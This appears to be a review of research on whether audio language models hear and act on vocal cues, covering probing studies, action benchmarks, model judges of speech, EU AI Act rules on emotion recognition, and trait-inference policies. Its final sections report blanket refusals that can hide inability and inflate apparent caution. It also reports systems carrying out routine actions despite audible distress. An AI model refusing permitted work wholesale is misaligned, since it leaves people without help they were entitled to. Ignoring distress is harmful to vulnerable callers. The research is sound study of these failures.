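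| Tasks | Models | *O* | *T* | *S* | *H* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | 19 open models | 46.7% | 36.9% | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| Whole recording | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 47.6% | 27.7 | 23.8 |
| Pattern within it | 19 open models | 33.5% | 30.4% | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Pattern within it | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 49.0% | 26.4 | 22.6 |

Gemini clearly uses the voice. The open models use it much less, and hardly at all for stress, pauses and other patterns within a recording. But better use of the voice doesn't explain all of Gemini's lead. On traits of the whole recording, Gemini scored slightly higher with a synthetic reading than the average open model did with the real voice. Its lead over that average was 28.6 points with the original recording and 10.7 points without it.

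A model that can hear emotion in a voice may still gain little from the recording if the words already reveal most of the answers. For example, if the words are enough to answer 60 of 100 questions about emotion, the recording can add at most 40 correct answers. Because the gain depends on the questions as well as the model, it is fair to compare two models' gains only when both answered the same questions.

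The correct answers also inherit the problems of the original corpora. Some, for example, come from IEMOCAP, whose raters could see the actors.

Another way to control for the words is to keep them the same. In *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a model compares pairs of clips, and 47% of the pairs have matching transcripts. This works well for acted sentences, but people on the telephone rarely repeat the same words in different moods.

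### Cues inside the model that don't reach the answer

A model with a small recording gain may have lost the acoustic information, or it may retain the information but not use it. Researchers investigate this with linear probes. A linear probe takes the numbers that represent a clip at one layer, multiplies each by a weight, and uses the sum to choose an answer. Researchers train only these weights, not the model. If such a simple calculation can identify which of two utterances has the higher pitch, that layer must contain the pitch information in an accessible form.

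Peng and colleagues joined pairs of utterances by the same speaker and shifted their pitch in opposite directions. In Gemma-4 12B, a probe at an early layer identified the higher-pitched utterance 97.9% of the time. When asked directly, the model was right 49.4% of the time, no better than chance. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the figures were 88.0% and 54.3%.

For many cues, probes did worse at later layers, so some information fades within the model. But fading can't explain every failure. A probe at Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's last layer still identified which of four words was drawn out with 96.2% accuracy, while the model's own answers were right 37.1% of the time.

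Other researchers have found similar gaps. In Qwen2-Audio, Banerjee and colleagues' probe recovered the speaker's gender perfectly from the information that reaches the language model, yet the model's answers followed a false written claim about gender 95% of the time. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) uses experiments on four open models to make the same argument about prosody. Pang and colleagues found that cues such as pitch and volume were often clearest in the middle layers of Audio Flamingo 3's audio encoder and weaker where the encoder passes its output to the language model. They suggest that training encoders for transcription makes them discard acoustic information that doesn't help identify words.

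Probes have an advantage over the models, however, because they are trained on labelled examples of the exact question. For the pitch comparison, they are also given the point where one utterance ends and the other begins, which the models are not. Peng and colleagues therefore acknowledge that the gap between probe and model doesn't by itself prove that the model fails to use information it has.

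A probe could get the right answers in VoxParadox from the words alone, by learning to reverse what the speaker claims. When a speaker claims to be female, the correct answer is always "male". Emotions also come in fixed pairs, so a claim to be happy goes with a sad voice. Pang and colleagues' second experiment doesn't have this problem because it used celebrity interviews, where speakers don't systematically misdescribe themselves. Probes still did much better than the model on many tasks.

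### Pain in the voice

Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, used recordings of 51 people who held a hand in ice-cold or warm water while reading everyday sentences unrelated to pain. The speakers also rated their pain aloud. For the same speakers in the same condition, pain could therefore be judged only from the voice in the sentence clips, but from the words in the rating clips.

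Seven models classified whether the speaker was in pain. Their unweighted average recall was between 48% and 50% on the neutral sentences, which is what guessing would give, and between 89% and nearly 100% on the spoken ratings. Giving the models 20 labelled examples from the same speaker hardly helped with the neutral sentences. Most models answered "no pain" almost every time, but gpt-realtime answered "pain" for 85% of the clips labelled "no pain".

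The models' target should be well below 100%, because the labels are the speakers' own pain ratings from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 counted as no pain and 4 or more as pain. Two people who feel the same pain could easily fall on different sides of that line. The best probe on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's audio encoder was a small neural network, which reached 74.1% on new speakers. The best linear probe reached 68.8%. So the voice carries information about pain, but perhaps not much.

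Li and colleagues then tested whether the models could detect the relevant cues. They exaggerated one cue at a time and asked the models which of two clips was, for example, louder or higher in pitch. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 96% of the time for loudness and 100% for pitch, yet it couldn't recognise pain. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B was near chance on both cues.

Finally, they measured the cues with software and gave the models the results as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had to choose which of two recordings of the same sentence by the same speaker showed more pain. It scored 49.5% with the audio and transcript, 81.7% when the measurements were added, and 89.4% with the measurements and no audio. Evidently, it had learned how pain affects a voice but could apply this only to written numbers. The benefit was much smaller when the models judged one recording after seeing 20 examples, and it disappeared when they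 judged a single recording with nothing to compare it to.

### Training models to use the voice

If the information is already inside a model, a modest amount of training might enable the model to use it in its answers. In two models, Peng and colleagues trained small additions to the layers where the probes' accuracy declined. They used about 104,000 questions on 219 hours of audio, much of it altered by software so that the correct answer was known for certain. To preserve the models' ability to understand words, they also penalised any change in the models' answers to 16,000 questions about content. This penalty kept accuracy on the tasks where words suffice within one point of the original, compared with falls of 10.5 points in Gemma-4 12B and 5.6 in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B without it.

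Audio language models usually pass only the encoder's last layer to the language model. Pang and colleagues added a small network that uses the question to set how much each of five layers contributes, so that a question about pitch can draw on a layer where pitch is still clear. They then trained the language model to prefer right answers to wrong ones, without using any VoxParadox clips.

| Model | Test | Before | After |
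|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 12B | Whole recording | 34.7% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-4 12B | Pattern within it | 35.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Whole recording | 56.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Pattern within it | 34.0% | 78.4% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | VoxParadox | 17.4% | 65.2% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Voice questions in MMSU | 37.7% | 54.8% |
| Qwen2-Audio | VoxParadox | 14.9% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2-Audio | Voice questions in MMSU | 34.4% | 63.3% |

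The most important result for Pang and colleagues' method is its improvement on MMSU, a benchmark of ordinary speech questions. A model could do better on VoxParadox just by learning to disregard what speakers say, but that wouldn't help when the words are truthful. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, the recording gain *S* accounted for 69% to 94% of each increase, so most of the improvement came from the sound.

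The gains were uneven. After training, Qwen2-Audio scored at least 96% on VoxParadox's comparisons of pitch, volume, speed and vocal range, but 27.5% on intonation and 30% on speaker identity, which is close to guessing. Peng and colleagues' training questions had the same format as those in 34 of the test tasks, so the models may partly have learned how to answer that kind of question. Seven other tasks, about emotion and sarcasm in conversation, used formats that were not in the training. On average across those seven, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B improved by 4.3 points and Gemma-4 12B got worse by 4.1.

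Banerjee and colleagues tried to repair Qwen2-Audio without training it. Making the audio signal up to five times stronger inside the model didn't help. When the model wrote free descriptions of the speaker, blocking its access to the false text in its middle layers reduced the share of descriptions that repeated the false claim from 100% to about 40%. But this method would also block true text, and the researchers did not test cases where the recording was unclear and the text was right. A telephone company would need that test, because most of its callers describe themselves truthfully.

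## Does a model that hears a trait act on it?

A model can correctly identify a cue in a caller's audio and still act as if it had received only the words. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested 28 systems on a call in which a customer agrees to let an energy company's automated agent cut off the supply on Friday, while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the monitor when asked what was audible, but three scheduled the disconnection, and none applied the hold that British rules on vulnerable customers require.

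### Why a test of action needs a rule

A designer needs a reliable label for a cue to test whether a system can name it, and also needs a rule for the right response to test whether the system acts on it. Suppose a sobbing caller tells a debt collector that forty dollars is all she has until Friday. Every listener may agree that she sounds distressed, but that label doesn't settle whether the collector should take the payment or review her case for hardship. Without a rule, the test would only measure agreement with the designer's opinion.

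A frustrated customer who asks for the opening hours should get the same hours as a calm one, so an unchanged answer doesn't show whether a model missed the frustration or detected it and rightly ignored it. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) separates these cases by combining neutral and frustrated wording with neutral and frustrated voices, and by testing whether the model recognises the frustration in the same clips.

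A good test distinguishes three possible causes of a wrong action: the system missed the cue, lacked the rule for acting on it, or had both but failed to combine them.

### Crying, frightened and sarcastic callers

In June 2026, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* reported a small test of four commercial systems that hold live spoken conversations: GPT Realtime 2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash. Each system handled three kinds of call, five times each, in which the caller's words suggested one action and the voice suggested another.

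| Call | Caller's voice | Calls in which the system followed the words |
|---|---|---|
| A dispatcher rings back after an emergency call drops, and the caller says everything is fine | Crying | 20 of 20 |
| A bank checks an $8,400 transfer, and the caller authorises it | Frightened | 19 of 20 |
| A community centre seeks volunteers, and the caller agrees | Sarcastic | 20 of 20 |

The researchers also asked each system directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic. Three of the four reliably answered yes for the emotional clips and did so less often for neutral versions of the same words. One of these, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, got every answer right. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, did not distinguish the versions well and called the sincere volunteer sarcastic in all 20 attempts. Flash may therefore have failed because it misjudged the voice, but the other three had usable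 information that did not affect their decisions.

People could hear the cues. Five listeners heard the intended emotion in all 15 judgements of the emotional clips and in 4 of 15 judgements of the neutral ones. There were only six clips, all synthetic, so the repeated runs show how consistently the systems responded to those clips, but not how they would respond to other callers.

The right action is also clearer in some calls than in others. The dispatcher's instructions described a short, routine callback and didn't mention tone of voice. The recruiter's instructions included listening for whether the caller's agreement matched their real willingness, so that failure is harder to excuse.

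When the researchers added an explicit rule against approving a transfer on the words alone if the customer sounded under pressure, the systems escalated 15 of the 20 transfers requested in a frightened voice and still approved 16 of the 20 requested in a calm one. With a similar rule for the emergency callback, the systems kept the line open in only one of 20 calls. Stating a rule can therefore help a lot, but not reliably.

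The same researchers tested accent and age, but only by asking systems to name them. Five voices with different accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands. GPT Realtime 2 mostly named the country in the passage and cited pronunciation features that were not in the recording. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus did much better on some voices, identifying the Indian accent in 13 of 15 attempts and the Australian and French accents in 10 each, but never identified the Mandarin accent. Human listeners were right in 19 of 25 judgements.

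In the age test, four older-sounding voices read monologues written for a small child. GPT Realtime 2 never gave an adult age in 40 attempts, and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus gave one twice, although the instructions told them to trust the voice if it conflicted with the content. Gemini gave an adult age 19 times but did poorly on most accents, so success with one trait is weak evidence of success with another.

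### VoxParity's 183 scenarios

Mangla's benchmark, VoxParity, tests action on a much larger scale, with 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including banking, healthcare and emergency services. Each scenario keeps the caller's words fixed and changes how they sound or what else is audible. The system chooses from a menu of actions, and a program checks whether it chose the right action with the right details, so no person or model has to judge the response.

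| Fixed words | What the recording adds | What the words suggest | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A routine radio check from a boat | A faint mayday underneath | Continue routine traffic | Acknowledge the mayday and impose radio silence |
| A bet on the usual account | A child's voice | Place the bet | Suspend the bet and verify the customer's age |
| A patient reads back a prescription | Noise over the drug's name | Confirm it | Ask the patient to repeat it |
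| A hotel guest asks for help with bags | A frightened whisper | Send a porter | Alert security discreetly |

The betting example requires only enough doubt about age to trigger a check, not an exact age. The rules come from regulations, official guidance and established practice in each sector. Mangla decided how they applied to each call, and some of those decisions are debatable. Nineteen of the scenarios have no written source, so Mangla leaves them out of any conclusion that depends on having one.

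A system could choose many correct actions from the words alone, so VoxParity includes a pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the call and a text model chooses the action. Most of the 28 systems can also receive the exact transcript instead of the recording. Let *A* be the average credit for a system's actions when it receives the audio and *T* its average credit with the exact transcript. Its gain over the pipeline is

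$$\text{gain}=(A_{\text{system}}-T_{\text{system}})-(A_{\text{pipeline}}-T_{\text{pipeline}})$$

The second bracket removes the effect of transcription. If noise hides a drug's name, for example, Whisper may leave a gap in the transcript that changes the pipeline's action, even though the text model never receives the sound. On the 206 calls with an audible cue, the second bracket was only 0.01. Since gemini-3.7-flash scored 0.57 with audio and about 0.33 with the transcript, its gain was 0.57 − 0.33 − 0.01 = 0.23.

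A system passed if its gain was reliably above zero, after a correction for testing many systems at once. Five systems could not take a transcript, and 11 of the other 23 passed. Only one of the seven live conversation systems among those 23 passed. The median score of all 28 systems on calls with a cue was 0.34, the same as the pipeline's.

A system can pass without responding well to particular cues. Voxtral Small passed mainly because it chose an action more often when it received audio (65% of recordings) than when it received text (37% of transcripts). Mangla's stricter check requires the right action for every version of the same words. Voxtral Small met this standard in 2% of 130 scenarios, compared with 35% for the best system, gemini-3.7-flash.

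### Missed protection and needless protection

The systems sometimes carried out the routine request when the sound warranted protection, and sometimes took an unnecessary protective step on an ordinary call.

| | Routine action when the sound called for protection | Protective action on an ordinary call |
|---|---|---|
| Words-only pipeline | 58% | 15% |
| All 28 systems | 41% | 12% |
| Four leading systems | 34% | 18% |
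| Volunteers | 18% | 21% |

Some of the imbalance comes from the design, because on every protective call the words point to the unsafe action. But for the systems that could also take transcripts, sound lowered the rate of unsafe routine actions from 54% to about 42%, without increasing needless protection.

The volunteers' scores are a rough comparison. About 20 people chose actions in a browser game, and one of them supplied 23% of the 638 answers. In 104 scenarios, the systems saw written policies that the game did not show the volunteers, which may have lowered the volunteers' scores. The game also told them that the caller's voice determined the right move, which may have raised their scores. The results show that people can often act on these cues, but they don't measure the performance of trained call handlers.

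### How much of the failure is in hearing?

On the cues that both groups judged, the four leading systems recognised 77% and the volunteers 79%, after a correction for guessing. Mangla calculated that perfect recognition would raise the leading systems' average credit by 0.04, while perfect decisions would raise it by 0.28.

This comparison depends on how the clips were selected. No person had rated 247 of the 309 scored clips. A Gemini model admitted them after judging that the intended cue was audible. On 61 clips that people had also checked, the model agreed with them only a third of the time, and in every disagreement it rejected a clip that people had accepted. The filter therefore probably favoured cues that models recognise easily. On 39 cues that human listeners had confirmed, most of which the filter had rejected, the leading systems recognised 35% and the volunteers 75%. Better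 hearing might matter more on ordinary calls than Mangla's calculation suggests.

Even so, deciding how to act is clearly part of the problem. The leading systems gained 0.33 over the pipeline on emotional calls when the scenario stated its rule, but had no detectable gain when it didn't. Some of the errors made without a stated rule may be reasonable disagreements about what an agent should do, since nobody had told the system what the company wanted.

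Mangla then gave gemini-3.7-flash a written description of the caller's voice and, where a call had lacked a rule, added one. The share of emotional calls the model handled correctly rose from 40% to 83%. The 83% is an upper limit on what such help could achieve, because the description came from the instructions for synthesising the voice, and another language model wrote the rules from notes that already described the intended response.

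The kind of emotion also mattered. The leading systems followed the words in only 6% of cases when they recognised an acute state such as panic, gasping or grief, but in 52% when they recognised a quieter one such as confusion, resignation or sarcasm. The volunteers showed the same contrast, though less strongly. Mangla grouped the emotions after looking at the results, so the contrast needs a fresh test.

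Of the 309 clips, 298 used the same synthetic voice. Mangla also recorded human versions of 26 scenarios, and gemini-3.7-flash again clearly beat the pipeline on them. However, a single speaker, who knew the hypothesis, voiced all of those recordings. Neither set shows how results would vary across real callers' voices.

### Writing the cue down before acting

*Hear2Act* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model does better when it turns what it hears into text. In each of the 480 scenarios, a customer has three needs that they don't mention in their first request. The assistant asks questions and recommends options until it settles on one. If a flight is at the wrong time of day, the customer may say only "That could work", in a hesitant voice. The assistant should then ask what is wrong instead of booking the flight.

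The table gives the average success of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Qwen2-Audio at finding the best of 11 options.

| What the assistant receives | Success |
|---|---|
| Transcript | 14.3% |
| Transcript and audio | 15.1% |
| Transcript and the model's own written judgement of whether the customer is satisfied | 39.6% |
| Transcript and the correct answer to that question | 40.5% |

The sound helped only after the model had turned it into a written judgement. Both models are small and old, but *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) likewise found that models often encode vocal cues without using them.

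In VoxParity, by contrast, asking gemini-3.7-flash to describe the call before acting raised its score by only 0.03, which could be due to chance. The form of the note may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question directly relevant to the next step, whereas Gemini wrote open-ended descriptions that often understated the emotion, such as "stressed and weary" for a sobbing caller. The telephone company could therefore have its system answer a specific question before choosing an action, such as whether the caller sounds distressed enough for a hardship review.

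### Models as judges of speech

Developers also use audio language models to judge other systems' speech, because human listeners are slow and expensive. A judge might hear two synthetic clips and decide which sounds more elderly, or which reply better suits an upset caller. If the judge doesn't use the voice in its decision, developers will reward the wrong system.

*ParaPairAudioBench* tests such judges on 5,175 pairs of clips, covering style, speaking rate, emphasis, age and gender. The judge chooses the clip that better fits an instruction or declares a tie. Five models averaged 32 points below the human average of 79.2%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 61.5%. People judged only 250 of the pairs, so the choice of pairs could explain a small difference, but it is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

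Ties, in which both clips fit the instruction equally well or equally badly, caused much of the trouble. The next table separates them from pairs in which one clip is better.

| Trait | People, one better | People, tie | Gemini, one better | Gemini, tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 86.0% | 85.3% | 79.0% | 18.0% |
| Emphasis | 95.3% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 19.3% |
| Age | 66.7% | 38.7% | 77.5% | 35.5% |
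| Gender | 86.0% | 75.3% | 84.9% | 43.4% |

Gemini is nearly as good as people at choosing the better clip on several traits, but it usually picks one even when neither is better. A developer comparing two equally good synthesisers could mistake those choices for a real difference. The order of the clips can make this worse. SpeechJudge, a model trained to judge how natural speech sounds, was on average 29.4 points more accurate when the better clip came second.

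The judges were also less accurate when the two clips had different words. On style, Gemini's accuracy was 83.8% when the transcripts matched and 36.6% when they didn't, while people scored about 86% and 85%. A judge that passes a test with matching sentences may therefore fail on ordinary speech.

The age results reflect the test as much as the judges. People gave the expected answer only 52.7% of the time, and their agreement with one another was low (kappa = 0.365). Gemini's slightly higher accuracy of 56.5% therefore doesn't establish that it is better than people at judging how old a speaker sounds.

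### Same words, two voices, two replies

In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested audio language models as judges of spoken replies. They synthesised speech with the same words in two emotions and wrote a suitable reply to each version. In the ordinary task, the judge hears one version and chooses between the two replies, so guessing scores 50%. In the matching task, it hears both versions and must pair each with its reply.

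Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.0% on matching but 65.3% on the ordinary task, even when told to attend to the speaker's emotion. Most developers need a model that does well on the ordinary task, because a real user speaks only once. Good results on matching would give them false confidence.

But the ordinary task was hard for people too. Their median accuracy was 63%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's, and some replies probably fit both emotions. People didn't do the matching task, and they might also have improved with both versions to compare.

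A second task gives clearer evidence against the judges. In a longer conversation, the user becomes frustrated after one of two failures by the assistant, and the right reply addresses that failure. The two versions of the conversation use the same words. People's median accuracy was 90%, while no model exceeded 54.5% on the ordinary task.

Miller and colleagues also split the single-utterance task into two steps. They asked the judge to name the emotion, and separately gave it the emotion in writing and asked it to choose the reply. Even when Gemini 3 Pro got both steps right, it chose the wrong reply from the recording 26% of the time. Some correct steps must have been lucky guesses, so the true rate of failing to combine the two abilities is probably lower. GPT-4o more often failed at the first step. The two models would therefore need different fixes, which you couldn't tell from their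 overall scores alone. The pattern of errors was nearly the same when the researchers replaced the synthetic user speech with human recordings.

### When a model writes the answer key

Developers often use one model to label the data on which they test another, and VoxParity's clip filter is an example. If both models make the same mistakes, the test counts those mistakes as correct.

Suppose a model labels 100 clips and gets 20 wrong. System A repeats all the model's labels, including the errors, and scores 100%. System B matches human listeners on every clip and scores 80%. The test ranks the worse system first, and labelling another million clips this way wouldn't change that. This mistake is most likely when the labelling model and the system being tested come from the same company or were trained on the same data.

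Agreement with human labels doesn't always show that a judge used the recording, either. In *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave six judges a written description of acted speech that included an emotion classifier's answer. Five scored 80%, the same as the classifier. When the researchers supplied the recording with a wrong emotion label, five scored 10% or less. With wrong labels for the language being spoken, four judges were almost always right, because they could identify the language from the recording. A developer who supplies a classifier's answer as a hint may therefore get that answer back, apparently confirmed by a second model.

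People can limit this circularity by checking a random sample of the labels without seeing the model's answers. In the example, a sample of 200 clips would show an error rate of about 20%, give or take 5.5 points. The developer could also score both systems on those 200 human labels, and would find that B is better. Several people should hear each clip.

The sample has to include clips that the model rejected. Checking only the clips that VoxParity's filter accepted would have revealed none of the 41 disagreements between the filter and people. The sample should also be large enough to compare error rates across emotions and accents.

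Some benchmarks already check their model judges against people. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) does so on 416 pairs, a random 5% of each task. *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026) had people choose between written descriptions of how someone speaks. The ranking of 14 systems from these votes correlated at 0.895 with the model judges' ranking. On individual pairs, people and judges agreed more often when the judges scored the two descriptions further apart, agreeing on 14 out of 15 where the gap was largest. Such judges can be good enough to rank systems that differ clearly, but people should still decide the close cases.

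## When should a system decline to infer a trait?

Whether a refusal counts as a failure depends on what is being tested. Zhang and colleagues counted it as an error when a model declined to name an emotion. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests whether audio language models leak information about the speaker, so a correct guess is the worrying result. The reply "I can't tell where this person is from" would therefore be wrong in an accent test but right in a privacy test. Before scoring responses, testers have to decide whether they want the model to answer.

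Whether a system should infer a trait depends on how the inference will be used, since the same clip and label can serve different purposes. A developer needs software that identifies Nigerian accents to check whether speech recognition fails Nigerian callers, but that software should not help a landlord screen out Nigerian tenants. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) covers several such uses in one benchmark, which tests whether models work equally well for different groups, whether they stereotype those groups, and whether they adapt their replies to them. A speaker's age should not affect a transcript, but it might reasonably change how a model explains a medicine.

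### Descriptions, impressions and claims

A system can also describe the sound, report how the speaker comes across, or make a claim about the person.

| Statement | What could show that it is right |
|---|---|
| "The voice is raised" | A measurement, compared with the speaker's usual voice |
| "She sounds angry" | The votes of listeners who heard the same clip |
| "She is angry" | At least her own report |
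| "He sounds Nigerian" | The votes of listeners who know Nigerian accents |
| "He is from Nigeria" | His account of where he grew up |

Some of these statements can be true of a recording while others are false. For example, a system could have accurately described the voices in Morgan and colleagues' clear speech and correctly predicted that listeners would hear anger, but still been wrong to call the speakers angry.

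Some developers restrict trait inference in their training data. *AURAL* (2026) describes a speech model that learns from written reasoning about how people sound. The reasoning may mention perceived age, gender or accent only as an impression that matters for the reply, for example when a child's voice calls for simpler wording. It must not include conclusions about personality, illness or social status. However, other models wrote the reasoning, and the developers acknowledge that it may still carry those models' biases about age, gender and accent.

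### What counts as emotion recognition in EU law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, makes a similar distinction. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions of natural persons" from their biometric data. Biometric data include measurements of a person's voice, even if these couldn't identify the person.

Recital 18, part of the act's explanatory preamble, gives a non-exhaustive list of emotions that includes six of the eight categories in the MSP-Podcast corpus, all but fear and neutral. The recital excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so the pain detection that Li and colleagues tested would fall outside the definition. It also excludes "readily apparent" expressions, such as a raised voice or a whisper, unless a system uses them to infer an emotion. According to the European Commission's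 *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025), for example, a broadcaster can count how often its newsreaders smile without doing emotion recognition, but software that concludes that a newsreader is happy is doing emotion recognition.

A company that changes "angry" to "sounds angry" on a manager's screen is probably still using emotion recognition, though the new wording makes the system harder to classify. The European Commission warns developers not to evade the rules by calling an emotion an attitude, and it treats a system as emotion recognition if the system finds that a person is showing an angry attitude.

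Software that infers emotion only from written text falls outside the definition, because text is not biometric data. A company could apparently analyse transcripts of its calls without falling under these rules, although data protection law would still apply. The definition is less clear about an audio language model that receives the recording but answers mostly from the words. Comparing the model with a transcript-only baseline would at least show how much the voice contributes to its answers.

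### Employees, students and callers

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Several of the European Commission's examples involve voices or could easily do so.

| Use | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger, for instance to help employees cope | Not covered by this ban |
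| An employee uses the software only for personal training | Allowed if the results can't affect assessment or promotion |
| An employer judges job applicants' emotions | Banned |
| An employer looks for burnout or depression | Banned |
| Software detects a driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | Not emotion recognition |
| Software analyses voices in emergency calls | Not covered by this ban |

The ban's medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers only therapeutic use of certified medical devices, and the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not preventing theft or fraud. In education, the ban depends on who chose the software. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that recognises emotion, but a school may not require its students to use it.

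An employer may check whether an employee who answers its calls is fatigued, because fatigue is a physical state, but it is not allowed to check her for burnout. A few seconds of a flat voice can't show which of them she has, so the system's purpose matters more than the sound. Of the two voices on each call, the employer may analyse only the customer's. The European Commission accepts that some systems aimed at other people will also pick up employees, provided that the organisation takes precautions and the employees aren't harmed as a result. The company could record the two sides of each call separately and analyse only the customer's.

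Recital 44 of the act also cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition and lists three shortcomings: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. The European Commission's guidelines refer to Barrett and colleagues' review.

The ban contains no accuracy threshold. Monitoring employees' moods would be illegal even with a perfect system, while a poor one might be legal for monitoring customers. The scientific doubts can't explain this difference, but the recital also cites intrusion into people's rights and freedoms and the weak position of workers and students, which can. Software that reliably detected the anger an employee was hiding from her manager would be more intrusive than software that guessed.

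### Which duties apply in December 2026

The workplace ban has applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July 2026, left the ban and the definition of emotion recognition unchanged. Outside workplaces and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk". The amendment postponed the requirements for that class, which include risk management, data quality and human oversight, until 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt from them until their design changes significantly. The amendment also added two bans, effective 2 December 2026, concerning AI-generated sexual material, including the "nudification" apps described in EUbusiness' *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps comes into force* (2026).

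Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition have had to tell the people exposed to it, no later than when the exposure begins. The European Commission (2026) confirms that this duty also covers software that classifies age or gender from biometric data, and that the notice may be spoken. The notice doesn't need to give a reason, and it doesn't make an otherwise unlawful system lawful. The telephone company may therefore estimate how angry its callers are if it tells them and complies with data protection law.

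According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the European Commission's draft guidelines don't classify software that assigns age or gender for advertising or age checks as high-risk. Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to deduce certain traits, including race, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Accent and nationality are not on that list, but using accent to deduce race would be illegal. The ban doesn't apply to labelling lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so it shouldn't prevent researchers from building an accent corpus.

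### OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o

Laboratories set their own rules. An early example is OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's capabilities, risks and safety tests. It separates "ungrounded inferences", which the audio can't support, from "sensitive traits", which a listener could plausibly infer.

| Question about the speaker | Examples | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded inference | Intelligence, race, occupation, appearance, political views | Refuse |
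| Sensitive trait | Accent, nationality | Give a hedged answer |

A refusal could therefore earn full marks. So could an answer that described how somebody sounded without asserting where they came from.

Which category a trait belongs in depends partly on evidence. Nationality seems to be in the wrong one if, as Feng and colleagues argue, nobody can reliably infer it from speech. A system should respond differently to accent and nationality, even though people often guess one from the other.

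Hedged answers also need to be checked for accuracy. If a test scores only how an answer is phrased, a model could pass by saying "They sound British" about every speaker. The answer is useful only if listeners who know the accents would say the same.

OpenAI's rule depends on what the audio can support, while the EU's workplace ban depends on whose emotion the system infers and where. If an employer asks how irritated an employee sounded, a hedged answer may satisfy OpenAI's rule and still break EU law.

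### What refusal protects and what it can hide

One argument for declining is that models may rely on stereotypes when a recording lacks the information they need. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (2026) describes a test with pairs of recordings by men and women who say the same words and have similar accents and ages. For each voice, the model must choose between two terms, such as two occupations in the same field, one held mostly by men and the other mostly by women. The recordings don't contain the answer, so a systematic difference between the model's choices for men and for women reveals a stereotype. Because the model has to choose, this part of the test can't show whether it would decline if allowed to.

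Another argument for declining is that a label can seem more certain than the evidence behind it. A manager who sees "angry" on a screen may not ask what the software measured, and a caller who never learns about the label can't dispute it. If the software had given no label, the manager would have had to ask the caller how they felt.

A rule against every inference from a voice would remove useful protection. A betting service couldn't respond to a child's voice, and a debt collector's system would have to ignore a caller's sobs. Neither system has to establish that the caller is a child or is distressed. The possibility that a caller is a child is enough to start an age check, and a caller who sounds distressed can be offered a hardship review without a permanent record that she was distressed. The company can also choose actions that do little harm if the inference is wrong.

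Refusals can also conceal a lack of ability. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash never named the correct accent for any speaker. If it had refused every question instead, its failure would have looked like respect for privacy. The same could happen with age, since *Personalization Without Stereotyping* reports that the open models DeSTA2.5 and Voxtral had trouble recognising children's voices, and that several models had more trouble with elderly speakers. A company that relied on such a model to protect children would need to know whether it declined to infer age because of a rule or because it couldn't tell.

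### Scoring ability and willingness separately

The grader in *HearSay Benchmark* records whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was correct. The benchmark also has a transcript-only baseline.

With such records, a tester can split ordinary accuracy into two parts. If a model answers *a* of *N* questions and gets *c* right, then

$$\frac{c}{N}=\frac{a}{N}\times\frac{c}{a}$$

When refusals count as errors, a model's overall accuracy is the share of questions it answers multiplied by its accuracy on those questions. In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, GPT-4o scored only 14.49% on recognising speakers, a test of identity rather than traits. The paper reports that it refused 89.5% of the questions and answered the rest correctly, although this would give an accuracy of 10.5%. The researchers suggest that a safety policy caused the refusals.

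That is plausible, but a perfect score on a tenth of the questions doesn't show how well the model would do on the rest, because it may have answered only the easiest ones. If it had been forced to answer every question, its accuracy could have been anywhere from *c*/*N* to (*c* + *N* − *a*)/*N*, or 10.5% to 100%. A developer could narrow this range by testing the model before training it to refuse. Outsiders could ask a related question that the policy permits, such as which of two voices sounds older.

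Measuring a model's willingness to infer traits requires both questions it should answer and questions it should refuse. For example, a test could include 100 questions about whether a caller might be a child, which the model should answer, and 100 about how intelligent a caller is, which it should refuse.

| System | Right answers about children | Refusals about children | Refusals about intelligence | Overall score |
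|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Answers everything | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| Refuses selectively | 72 | 10 | 90 | 81% |

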